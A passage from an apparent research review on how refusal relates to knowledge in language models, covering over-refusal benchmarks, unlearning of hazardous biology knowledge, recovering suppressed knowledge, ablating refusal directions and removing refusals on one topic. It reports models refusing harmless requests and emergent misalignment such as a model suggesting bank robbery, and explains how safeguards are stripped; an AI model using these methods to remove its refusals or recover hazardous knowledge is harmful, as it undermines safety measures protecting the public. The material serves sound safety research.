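Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the scores of the four letters, using questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple choice. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

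This causal result held only in Llama. In Qwen, the letter was harder to disrupt and refusal did not return. Even Llama was still far more likely to give the correct letter than to begin a refusal. Some increase in the probability of "I" would also be expected from arithmetic alone, because token probabilities add up to 1 and lowering those of the letters leaves more for other tokens.

Part of the effect may have a different explanation, because the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, before the letter appeared at layers 15 to 18. Most of the ablated heads were later still, in layers 24 to 31, and a choice made in later layers cannot weaken a signal in an earlier one. Something the model processes earlier, such as the instruction about how to answer, may both prevent the refusal and start the choice of a letter.

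In another experiment that supports this, Epifantsev and colleagues showed Llama the questions with all four options but varied the instructions. On 154 questions that it usually refused in open form, the probability of "I" was between about 0.34 and 0.52 when the prompt only described the task as multiple choice. It fell to about 0.05 when they also told the model to reply with only a letter. Whether Llama refused therefore depended largely on the kind of reply it had to give, since seeing the possible answers was not enough to stop it from refusing.

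This is consistent with the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that much of the refusal signal forms after the model has processed the request. It also means the two formats differ in more than the options. A letter reveals much less than a written explanation, so the model might treat giving a letter as less harmful. To separate this from competition between letters and refusals, researchers could measure the signal along the harmfulness direction in both formats. If it stayed strong in multiple choice, the model would be representing the request as harmful but not refusing it.

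### Refusal or ignorance

Multiple-choice questions can show that a model knows a fact it refuses to state. A harmless reply to an open question might mean that the model withheld the answer or did not know it. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) call the first case Harmless-Known and the second Harmless-Unknown. Their benchmark contains 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific fields, including chemistry, biology and pharmacology.

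In a pilot with five models, Jiang and colleagues asked each model whether it knew enough to answer harmless questions about the scientific terms in a request. If the model answered yes, they classified its harmless reply to the request as Harmless-Known. Only a small share of the harmless replies were classified as Unknown, so Jiang and colleagues concluded that most harmless replies came from alignment.

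The pilot relies on the models to judge their own knowledge, and a model may know enough to answer harmless questions about a substance but not the harmful request. The benchmark's construction also makes ignorance less likely, because Jiang and colleagues tested candidate requests on three small models and aimed to exclude those that none of the models answered harmfully. The difference between ignorance and refusal still matters for unlearning. They found that RMU slightly reduced harmful answers, mainly in biology, but a lower rate alone does not show whether a model lost knowledge or refused more often.

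*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a more direct test for ordinary facts, in which researchers repeat the questions a model declined and require an answer. If the answer is correct, the model probably did not decline out of ignorance. The WMDP experiment used multiple choice for the same purpose.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled the information available to five open models by asking them 346 harmful questions, first without documents and then with different sets of Wikipedia articles. The table shows how often the models gave the harmful information requested.

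| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles without it | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave far more harmful answers when they were given articles containing the information. They may therefore have given harmless replies without articles partly because they lacked the information, although the articles might also have weakened their refusals. Related articles did not have the same effect, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer only from the articles provided.

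Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used a language model to sort refusals by their stated reason: safety, lack of information, or something else. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with related articles and more common still with unrelated ones. For example, Phi-4 refused a question about a method of killing described in a book. Its stated reason without documents was that discussing the subject was not appropriate or safe. When the model was given articles about gardening, the response cited only the lack of that information in the documents.

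The question and the model were the same in both cases, so a refusal for lack of information does not show whether a model's safety refusals work. The sorting was also imperfect. It agreed with human annotators on about 85% of a sample, and most disagreements were over replies that began like a refusal but then gave information, which the annotators did not count as refusals.

### Harmless questions that models refuse

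Models also refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that they thought models should refuse for general users and 144 that they thought models should answer. Some of the 144 were borderline questions that asked for benign or widely known information on subjects such as virology and bioweapons.

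Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts but also 23.7% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% and 21.3%, respectively. Both models' mistaken refusals were concentrated in subjects close to the boundary, which suggests that the topic itself can trigger a refusal.

But most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Many did so because they rarely refused anything, but GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the hazardous prompts and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. A model can therefore refuse hazardous questions while answering harmless ones on nearby subjects, at least for part of the range.

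These results describe whole services rather than models alone, because Marshall and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filters as refusals. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and the share of those refusals issued by the service around the model rose from none to nearly all. A filter could produce the correlation with topic, as it could for the protein-design refusal rates discussed earlier.

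Safety training can make a model refuse many harmless requests that it previously answered. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with two versions that received extra safety training. On XSTest, a test of over-refusal, the original refused 1.6% of harmless requests, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful requests used for training. For example, if most training requests about growing viruses end in refusal, a model may learn to refuse any question on the topic. The paper reports that accounting for this wording during training gives a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions.

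Wording may also explain some failures to refuse. Both safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused every request in a test that stated the harmful aim directly, but were less reliable when they had to infer the aim from separate pieces of text. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's violation rate could be as low as zero on AdvBench, a set of mostly plainly worded harmful requests, but that it gave violating answers to 50.3% of the requests in their own benchmark. The two figures come from different automated judges, and the requests differ in more than vocabulary, so the gap does not measure the effect of wording alone.

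Context can also reduce over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests speech-input models on harmless queries that seem harmful, and finds that all of them refused less often when they also received a written description of the background. Their refusals therefore depended on more than suspicious words.

Over-refusal also varies by task within a single field. The commercial models in *HealMed* almost never refused medical questions, but *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports an average over-refusal rate of 11.9% across 72 models given harmless instructions for a healthcare robot. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of these instructions. So a medical subject alone does not trigger refusal in most models.

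Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts refusals to translate or rephrase harmful text, because the task itself is benign. A developer might want some of those refusals, so rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

Over-refusal is consistent with entanglement between refusal and topic, but either overlap or dependence could cause it. Either could do so even if the model had never learned the hazardous facts.

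### What censored models still know

Some models also withhold facts they have learned about politically censored subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or answer them falsely. They wrote 90 questions with the help of other models, compiled more than 1,500 facts that belonged in the answers, and sampled ten responses to each question.

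Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of the facts. Further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects raised this to 73%. That training did not contain the missing facts, so the censorship must have left much of the knowledge in place, as refusal training did for the hazardous facts in WMDP.

Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions that the models always refused, so their results may overstate how much the models know about censored subjects in general. The models also often gave false answers instead of refusing, which may involve a different mechanism from declining a harmful request.

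The models could still recognise many of their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues presented a model's answers as if another model had written them, the first model identified the false ones almost as accurately as an uncensored model did.

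## What unlearning a hazardous topic does to refusal

The censored Qwen3 models kept much of the knowledge they withheld, and unlearning may also leave hazardous knowledge in a model. A model that scores about 25% on WMDP after unlearning may have lost that knowledge, kept it but become unable to use it, or become too damaged to answer questions on any subject. If refusal is what blocks the knowledge, unlearning has added little to ordinary safety training. Unlearning could also damage refusal, and the developer would then have weakened one safeguard to build another.

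### Three reasons for a low score

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts, but the knowledge may persist in its parameters. In the second, the knowledge weakens in the model's internal representations but does not disappear. In true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. The survey describes true forgetting as an open challenge for large language models.

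Most current unlearning methods seem not to make a model truly forget. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) concludes that they largely obscure hazardous knowledge rather than erase it from the weights. *SoK* (2025) notes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, whereas RMU changes only three layers. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning" and has a separate category for methods that make a model unreliable or uninformative on chosen inputs, a description that fits RMU well.

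General damage to the model can also cause a low score, because a model that writes nonsense will fail a biology test along with every other test. One way to tell these cases apart is to train the unlearned model a little further on an unrelated subject. This training cannot teach the missing facts, so if the model recalls them afterward, it must still have had them.

| Reason for the low WMDP score | General ability | After training on an unrelated subject |
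|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is gone | Intact | WMDP score stays low |
| The knowledge is suppressed | Intact | WMDP score rises, general ability does not |
| The model is broken | Damaged | Both may rise together |

In August 2026, an individual researcher ran this test on six unlearned checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other groups had released the checkpoints, each made with a different method for removing the biology knowledge in WMDP. Four of the methods were RMU, NPO and a variant of each, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU. The other two were GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent, and IDK-AP, which trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I don't know". The researcher fine-tuned each checkpoint on school mathematics problems. The original model had scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

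| Checkpoint | WMDP biology, before | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

After training on mathematics problems, the RMU checkpoint regained about 92% of the accuracy it had lost, while its general ability fell slightly. The problems contain no virology, so RMU had probably suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. GradDiff had left its model at chance on MMLU. That model's MMLU score and its accuracy on the hazardous topic rose together, as one would expect if training had partly repaired a broken model.

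IDK-AP is harder to classify. Its WMDP score rose least, possibly because more of the knowledge was gone. But its MMLU score was low and fell further, so general damage may have kept the WMDP score down.

### Whether refusal hides the knowledge

If refusal were suppressing the knowledge, removing the refusal direction should restore WMDP accuracy. A search of each checkpoint for a direction that controlled refusal of harmful AdvBench prompts found a clean one only in ILU-RMU. That checkpoint refused 98% of the prompts with the direction in place and none without it. Removing the direction did not improve its WMDP accuracy. The 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points, compared with the roughly 39 points the checkpoint had lost in unlearning.

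This result is less informative than it looks, because Epifantsev and colleagues found that refusal has little influence on which answer letters ordinary models choose. A model that hid its knowledge only by refusing would therefore still score well on WMDP. Unlearned models score poorly, which was already a reason to suspect that something other than refusal lowers their scores. The experiment supports this for one checkpoint, but it does not test whether refusal also hides knowledge in written answers.

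Removing a different direction did restore much of the score. The researcher estimated how unlearning had shifted the activations on biology text and removed that shift. The ILU-RMU checkpoint regained 61% of its lost accuracy and the RMU checkpoint 57%. MMLU did not change, and control directions produced no significant recovery. So in ILU-RMU, what blocked the knowledge appears to be separate from what produced refusals. The IDK-AP checkpoint regained only 19%. The NPO checkpoint regained 64%, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its higher score may not reflect usable knowledge.

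Even in the RMU checkpoints, accuracy overstated the recovery. The researcher read a sample of written answers to questions where removing the shift had changed the chosen letter. The reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. It contradicted the chosen letter or made no sense in another 37% and 43%. But such reasoning was nearly as common where the checkpoints had chosen correctly all along, at 37% and 30%, compared with about 7% in the original model. Much of the confusion therefore came from unlearning itself rather than from a false recovery.

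This was a short individual project on one base model, with small samples of written answers. Three of the six checkpoints were too incoherent for the researcher to interpret their refusals. The clean result on refusal and knowledge comes from ILU-RMU alone.

### Written answers after unlearning

Open-ended questions show what an unlearned model does instead of giving the fact. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) evaluated nine unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They asked the WMDP biology questions in open-ended form and measured how often each model declined to answer or said it was uncertain. This rejection rate combines refusals with admissions of ignorance, so it does not show how often a model declined because a request was harmful.

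In Gu and colleagues' main comparison, the original model rejected 1.85% of the questions and the RMU model 1.36%, so RMU had not replaced the knowledge with refusals. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, the RMU model invented a description of it, and the NPO model repeated meaningless tokens. But the original model rejected so few questions that the small drop is weak evidence about whether RMU damaged refusal.

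IDK-AP had the opposite effect. Its model often declined to answer open-ended questions but remained highly accurate on multiple choice. Refusal hid knowledge that was still in the model, which Gu and colleagues call masked knowledge. The method does not always have this effect, since the IDK-AP checkpoint in the August audit scored only about 35% on multiple choice. The two versions may have differed in their base model or training.

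Adding the same "I don't know" training to an RMU model raised its rejection rate to 63.4%, but the model rejected only 26.2% of the questions both times they were asked. It therefore dropped about three-fifths of its initial rejections when asked again. Since RMU had already lowered the model's multiple-choice accuracy, the second answers may not have contained any real knowledge, but they show that its statements of ignorance did not reliably indicate what it knew.

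Gu and colleagues also found a sign of model damage that an ordinary WMDP score would miss. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option, always in last place, and models unlearned by gradient-ascent methods often chose it. But these models chose the last option about as often when it was an irrelevant sentence about the weather. When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models had learned to avoid the first four letters, not to recognise when they didn't know the answer.

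Refusals can also increase because a method makes a model uncertain. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained models to give equal probability to every option in questions about particular people. The models then refused over 90% of the time, and on probing questions they were as uncertain as if they were choosing at random. The removed facts were about individuals, not hazards, but the result illustrates why a higher refusal rate does not prove that unlearning strengthened a safety mechanism.

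### Refusal on topics outside the forget set

Losing refusals does the most harm on topics that were not unlearned, because the model still has that knowledge. AdvBench covers many kinds of harmful requests, so it gives some indication of whether a model still refuses on those topics. The original model in the August audit refused 98% of AdvBench prompts, and so did ILU-RMU. The RMU checkpoint refused fewer, and IDK-AP refused none.

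Training a model to decline biology questions need not preserve its refusal of harmful requests, because models seem to represent safety refusals differently from refusals for lack of ability. Further training on ordinary instructions can also remove most refusals, as Wei and colleagues found in Llama-2. IDK-AP may have done the same, whatever its forget set contained. General damage is another possibility, given the checkpoint's low MMLU score. The model's loss of refusal is therefore not good evidence that refusal depended on the removed biology.

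The ILU-RMU checkpoint is better evidence in the other direction, because its WMDP score fell by more than half while its refusal rate on AdvBench stayed the same. Unlearning can therefore lower a hazardous-knowledge score without a general loss of refusal. However, AdvBench consists mostly of plainly worded requests whose danger a model can recognise without specialist knowledge, so the result does not show whether the checkpoint still refused requests that only a biologist would recognise as dangerous.

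Jiang and colleagues gave their harmful scientific requests to two models before and after RMU and measured the share of answers in each subject that violated safety policies.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after | Mixtral-8x7B, before | Mixtral-8x7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 93.0% | 87.0% | 79.2% | 57.2% |
| Chemistry | 75.0% | 77.8% | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Medicine | 91.0% | 90.6% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
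| Pharmacology | 98.0% | 97.8% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Physics | 91.4% | 92.2% | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Psychology | 93.6% | 92.4% | 79.6% | 80.8% |

If RMU had badly damaged a shared refusal mechanism, violations should have risen in the other subjects. The largest rise was 3 points, in physics for Mixtral, which could easily be chance with 500 requests per subject. The test was not very sensitive, though, because both models already gave violating answers to most requests, and a violation rate that starts at 98% can hardly rise.

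The lower violation rate in biology is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either lost knowledge or more refusals, and Jiang and colleagues did not report refusal rates for this experiment. Mixtral could even have refused less often but lost so much knowledge that the rate still fell, or its answers could have been too confused to count as harmful. General damage is an unlikely explanation, since MMLU scores fell by only about one point in each model.

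### Unlearning with a refusal vector

RMU pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, which in a large space is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, asked what happens if the vector has a meaning. In one experiment, they computed a refusal vector $r$ from harmful and harmless instructions and trained the model with the forget loss

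$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x) - \big(M_{\text{frozen}}(x) + c\,r\big)\right\rVert^2$$

The target here is the original activation plus a multiple of $r$, whereas RMU uses the random vector alone. Training toward this target makes the model's activations on hazardous text resemble its activations on text it would refuse. A second experiment trained the model to remove the component along $r$ from its activations on hazardous text. Both experiments used biology and cybersecurity texts as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with random vectors for comparison.

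| Training on hazardous text | Test instructions | Refused | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harmless | 3.8% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| Random vector added | Harmless | 4.8% | 34.0% | 62.7% |
| Refusal vector added | Harmless | 100.0% | 31.8% | 62.5% |
| None | Harmful | 98.1% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| Random vector removed | Harmful | 98.1% | 57.5% | 63.4% |
| Refusal vector removed | Harmful | 1.9% | 38.4% | 55.1% |

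With the refusal vector added, Llama refused every harmless instruction, although the training changed its target only for biology and cybersecurity texts. The change must have spread well beyond those texts despite the retain set. MMLU fell by only 1.3 points, so a developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have concluded that the unlearning had succeeded. The effect was weaker in Zephyr-7B, where refusals of harmless instructions rose from 8.6% to 37.5%.

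The random vector lowered the WMDP score almost as much but barely affected refusals of harmless instructions. This experiment is the closest to ordinary RMU, and it suggests that lowering a hazardous-knowledge score does not in itself cause over-refusal. Dang and colleagues did not report how often the same model refused harmful instructions, which would be more useful to a developer worried about losing refusal.

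Removing the refusal vector reduced refusals of harmful instructions to 1.9% in Llama, and from 90.3% to 49.0% in Zephyr. Removing a random vector caused hardly any unlearning, so that comparison does little to explain the drop. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models would have kept refusing after another form of training that lowered the WMDP score equally.

Removing the refusal vector lowered Llama's WMDP score by 20 points, but the effect is not specific to refusal. In Zephyr, removing a truthfulness vector lowered the score to 32.9%, below the 36.8% from removing the refusal vector. The drop in Llama is therefore weak evidence that hazardous knowledge lies partly along the refusal direction. Llama's general ability also fell by nearly 9 points. The training probably disturbed the processing of hazardous text more broadly than the choice of vector suggests. Dang and colleagues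 acknowledge that their methods may only mask the knowledge.

### Removing secrets that a model has learned to refuse

Knowledge and refusal should interfere most when the refusals concern the same facts that a developer removes. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, created this situation with invented secrets, mainly in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Sweeney taught each model 64 secrets, trained it to refuse prompts about the projects they belonged to, and then tried to remove the secrets. For comparison, Sweeney trained an ideal model that received the same refusal training but never learned the secrets.

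The refusal margin $m$ is the log probability of a refusal minus the log probability of a compliant answer. Sweeney compared margins with a score called refusal closure:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{ideal}} - m_{\text{before}}}$$

A closure of 1 means refusal is as strong as in the ideal model, 0 means unlearning did not change refusal, and a negative value means unlearning weakened it.

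In five trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent gave an average closure of −43.4, even though its loss included a term for safety. NPO gave −1.33. RMU's closure stayed near 0, but the secrets remained easy to detect, so RMU preserved refusal without unlearning much. A single trial of gradient ascent on a 9-billion-parameter model gave −38.7.

These numbers do not translate directly into refusal rates, because they are multiples of the gap between the starting and ideal margins. Suppose the margin before unlearning was 5. If the ideal margin was 5.1, a closure of −43.4 would lower the margin to 0.66, and the model would still favour refusal by about two to one. If the ideal margin was 6, the same closure would lower the margin to −38.4, and the model would practically never refuse. The results show that gradient ascent did much more damage than NPO, but not how many requests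 each model would have answered.

Sweeney explains the damage by the shape of the safety loss $L$, which is low when the model refuses as trained. If unlearning moves the weights $\theta$ by a small distance $\alpha$ along a vector $d$, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(\theta + \alpha d) - L(\theta) \approx \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta) \cdot d + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. After refusal training, the gradient $\nabla L$ is close to zero, so the second term dominates. With $d$ of length 1 and a curvature $d^{\top} H d$ of 2, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01. With a curvature of 200, the same step raises it by 1. Gradient ascent can therefore damage refusal without targeting it, if making the secrets less likely happens to move the weights where the safety loss curves sharply. As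 Sweeney notes, the argument predicts the direction of the damage but not its size.

The order of training also mattered. Subtracting the weight change that had taught the secrets did not recover the ideal model, because refusal training had since altered how that change affected the weights. Correcting for this improved refusal in all 60 main trials, so the stored facts and the refusals did interact in this experiment. But Sweeney built in that connection by training refusals about the same projects as the secrets. A model's ordinary refusals about pathogens may be much less closely tied to its knowledge of biology.

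### Combining knowledge and refusal

Whether unlearning makes a model safer depends on both how much it still knows and how often it refuses. An illustrative calculation can combine the two. Suppose that a model knows a share $K$ of the facts users ask for and refuses a share $R$ of the requests, and that knowledge and refusal are independent. Out of 100 requests, it then states

$$100 \times K(1 - R)$$

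facts. To estimate $K$ from a multiple-choice accuracy $a$, assume as before that the model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, which gives $K = (a - 0.25)/0.75$. The original model in the August audit scored 73.2%, so it knew about 64% of the answers. The IDK-AP checkpoint scored about 34.9%, so it knew about 13%.

| Illustrative case | Facts stated before unlearning | Facts stated after unlearning |
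|---|---|---|
| Refusal falls from 98% to 0% | 1 | 13 |
| Refusal falls from 10% to 0% | 58 | 13 |
| Refusal falls from 98% to 0%, on a topic where the model still knows 64% | 1 | 64 |

In the first case, unlearning removes four-fifths of the knowledge but makes the model about ten times as likely to state a hazardous fact. In the second, it makes the model much safer. Unlearning makes the model less safe if its starting refusal rate is above about 79%, because the lost refusals then outweigh the lost knowledge. The last case is the worst because the developer gives up refusal on a topic without removing any knowledge.

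The 98% comes from AdvBench and the accuracies from WMDP. Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, refuses only about 10% of open WMDP questions, so the second case may be closer to the truth for the removed biology. The first case might apply to more openly harmful biology requests, but a WMDP score may not reflect what the model knows about the subjects of those requests.

Treating knowledge and refusal as independent is also an assumption. Epifantsev and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and refusal in two ordinary models, but unlearning could create one. Suppose an unlearned model knows 13 of 100 facts and refuses 50 of the 100 requests for them. If knowledge and refusal are independent, it states 6 or 7 facts. If it refuses every request it could have answered, it states none, and if it refuses only requests it could not have answered, it states all 13. Average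 accuracy and refusal rate are the same in all three cases, so researchers need to measure knowledge and refusal on the same questions, before and after unlearning.

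## What removing refusal on one topic does to other topics

Some developers want a model to refuse less without losing knowledge. A security professional may need a working demonstration of a known software flaw, and a medical chatbot has to give advice that a general assistant might decline to give. If refusals on different topics are entangled, training a model to answer these requests could also make it answer dangerous requests on other topics. This training is also a test of entanglement, but unlike unlearning, it changes the refusals and leaves the knowledge in place.

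### Two ways to reduce refusals for professionals

OpenAI already trains models to refuse less legitimate security work. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for vetted users. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in May. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not aim for a large gain in ability. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November with stricter protections against misuse.

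A developer can also leave the model unchanged and relax the filters around it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage hacking challenges five times each. The ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for verified defenders blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. The safeguards for authorised attack testing blocked none, and 34 succeeded. The model was the same each time, so the filters had been blocking an ability it already had. OpenAI uses both approaches, according to The Next Web. One of its programmes offers general models without the system-level cyber filters, and another offers models trained for security work.

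Relaxing a cybersecurity filter leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot change how the model itself responds to a question about biology. Training the model to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests can change its responses about biology if the same weights help produce refusals on both topics. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber includes no refusal rates for other topics, and the best evidence comes from much smaller open models.

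### Removing refusals in Mistral and Qwen

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna et al., 2026; first released as a 2025 preprint) reports the results of the refusal-removal experiment described earlier for two topics, cybersecurity and safety, in both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. "Safety" here means physical safety, and includes questions such as whether to put a fork in a wall socket as well as requests about bombs. The table shows refusal scores, in percent, before and after each change, and its last row gives accuracy on MMLU.

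| Topic | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed | Mistral, safety refusals removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed | Qwen, safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
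| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had limited effects on other topics. Mistral's safety score fell by 30 points, but its scores on most other topics hardly changed. Qwen's safety score fell by only 7 points, and its largest drop outside cybersecurity was about 10 points, on sensitive content.

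Removing safety refusals did much more damage. Mistral lost 61% of its safety refusals but 85% of its cybersecurity refusals, and Qwen lost 81% and 86%. The training seems to have weakened refusal in general, not just refusal of physically dangerous requests. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal directions for different kinds of request have similar effects.

A fully shared refusal mechanism would not explain why removing cybersecurity refusals affected other topics so much less than removing safety refusals did. The training prompts may account for the difference. The cybersecurity prompts came from one benchmark and covered two kinds of request, so the models could have learned a narrow exception for them. The safety prompts came from several benchmarks and were probably more varied. If variety was the cause, the spread reflects the choice of prompts as much as the entanglement between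 topics. In Qwen, the two changes also used different forms of training, so they are harder to compare.

MMLU accuracy barely changed in either model, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the lost refusals. This is partly because Mushtaq and colleagues selected versions of the models whose accuracy on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. They did not measure hazardous knowledge, and a model that stops refusing may still give a useless answer. In one example from the preprint, Qwen responded to a request about a nail bomb by confusing it with nail polish remover.

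An attempt to train Qwen out of its safety refusals failed, and the model began to refuse in computer code. Asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a short program whose answer was always "False". This is consistent with the earlier evidence that models can recognise harm after their usual refusals have weakened.

### Lower refusal and emergent misalignment

Mushtaq and colleagues call the loss of refusals on other topics emergent misalignment, but the term originally referred to broader misbehaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that Betley and colleagues introduced the term after GPT-4o, which they had trained to write insecure code, began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues found the same effect with other training data. After they trained GPT-4o on bad advice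 about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The user had not asked for anything illegal, so the problem was not a missing refusal.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Its 7% misalignment score came from a few narrow areas, and it showed no general malice. Training it on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version. A model that refuses very little is therefore not necessarily broadly misaligned, and a model can become misaligned even if it never had safety refusals to lose.

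The two problems also seem to respond differently to further training. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In the earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, training on 100 ordinary instructions removed most of Llama-2's refusals. The models differ, but the comparison is another reason to keep the terms separate.

Some of the results from Mushtaq and colleagues are closer to the original meaning. For bias and toxicity, they counted any answer that was not biased or toxic as a refusal, because a good answer to a loaded question often explains that there is not enough information. In one example, a user said a holy day had interfered with birthday plans and asked which of two friends, one Buddhist and one Muslim, was a religious extremist. The original Qwen declined to label either friend. After losing its safety refusals,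 it suggested that the Muslim friend might be stricter about religion. The lower bias score therefore reflects worse answers, while the lower cybersecurity score mainly reflects fewer refusals.

Even the ordinary refusal score is imprecise, because the automated judge is instructed to count harmless answers to harmful requests as refusals, along with answers such as "I don't have information on that". The score could therefore fall partly because the model gives fewer of these answers.

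### Adding refusal examples from other topics

Mushtaq and colleagues tried the remedy described earlier, adding refusals from the other topics to the training data. They tested it with both unlearning and ordinary fine-tuning, in which the models learned to answer safety requests. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Topic | Mistral, original | Mistral, unlearning with refusal examples | Mistral, fine-tuning with refusal examples | Qwen, original | Qwen, unlearning with refusal examples | Qwen, fine-tuning with refusal examples |
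|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (refusals to be removed) | 94.0 | 40.9 | 27.7 | 98.0 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 69.5 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 56.5 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 26.0 | 53.1 | 41.7 | 37.5 | 44.8 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 18.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1 | 58.2 | 56.1 | 71.7 | 70.2 | 63.0 |

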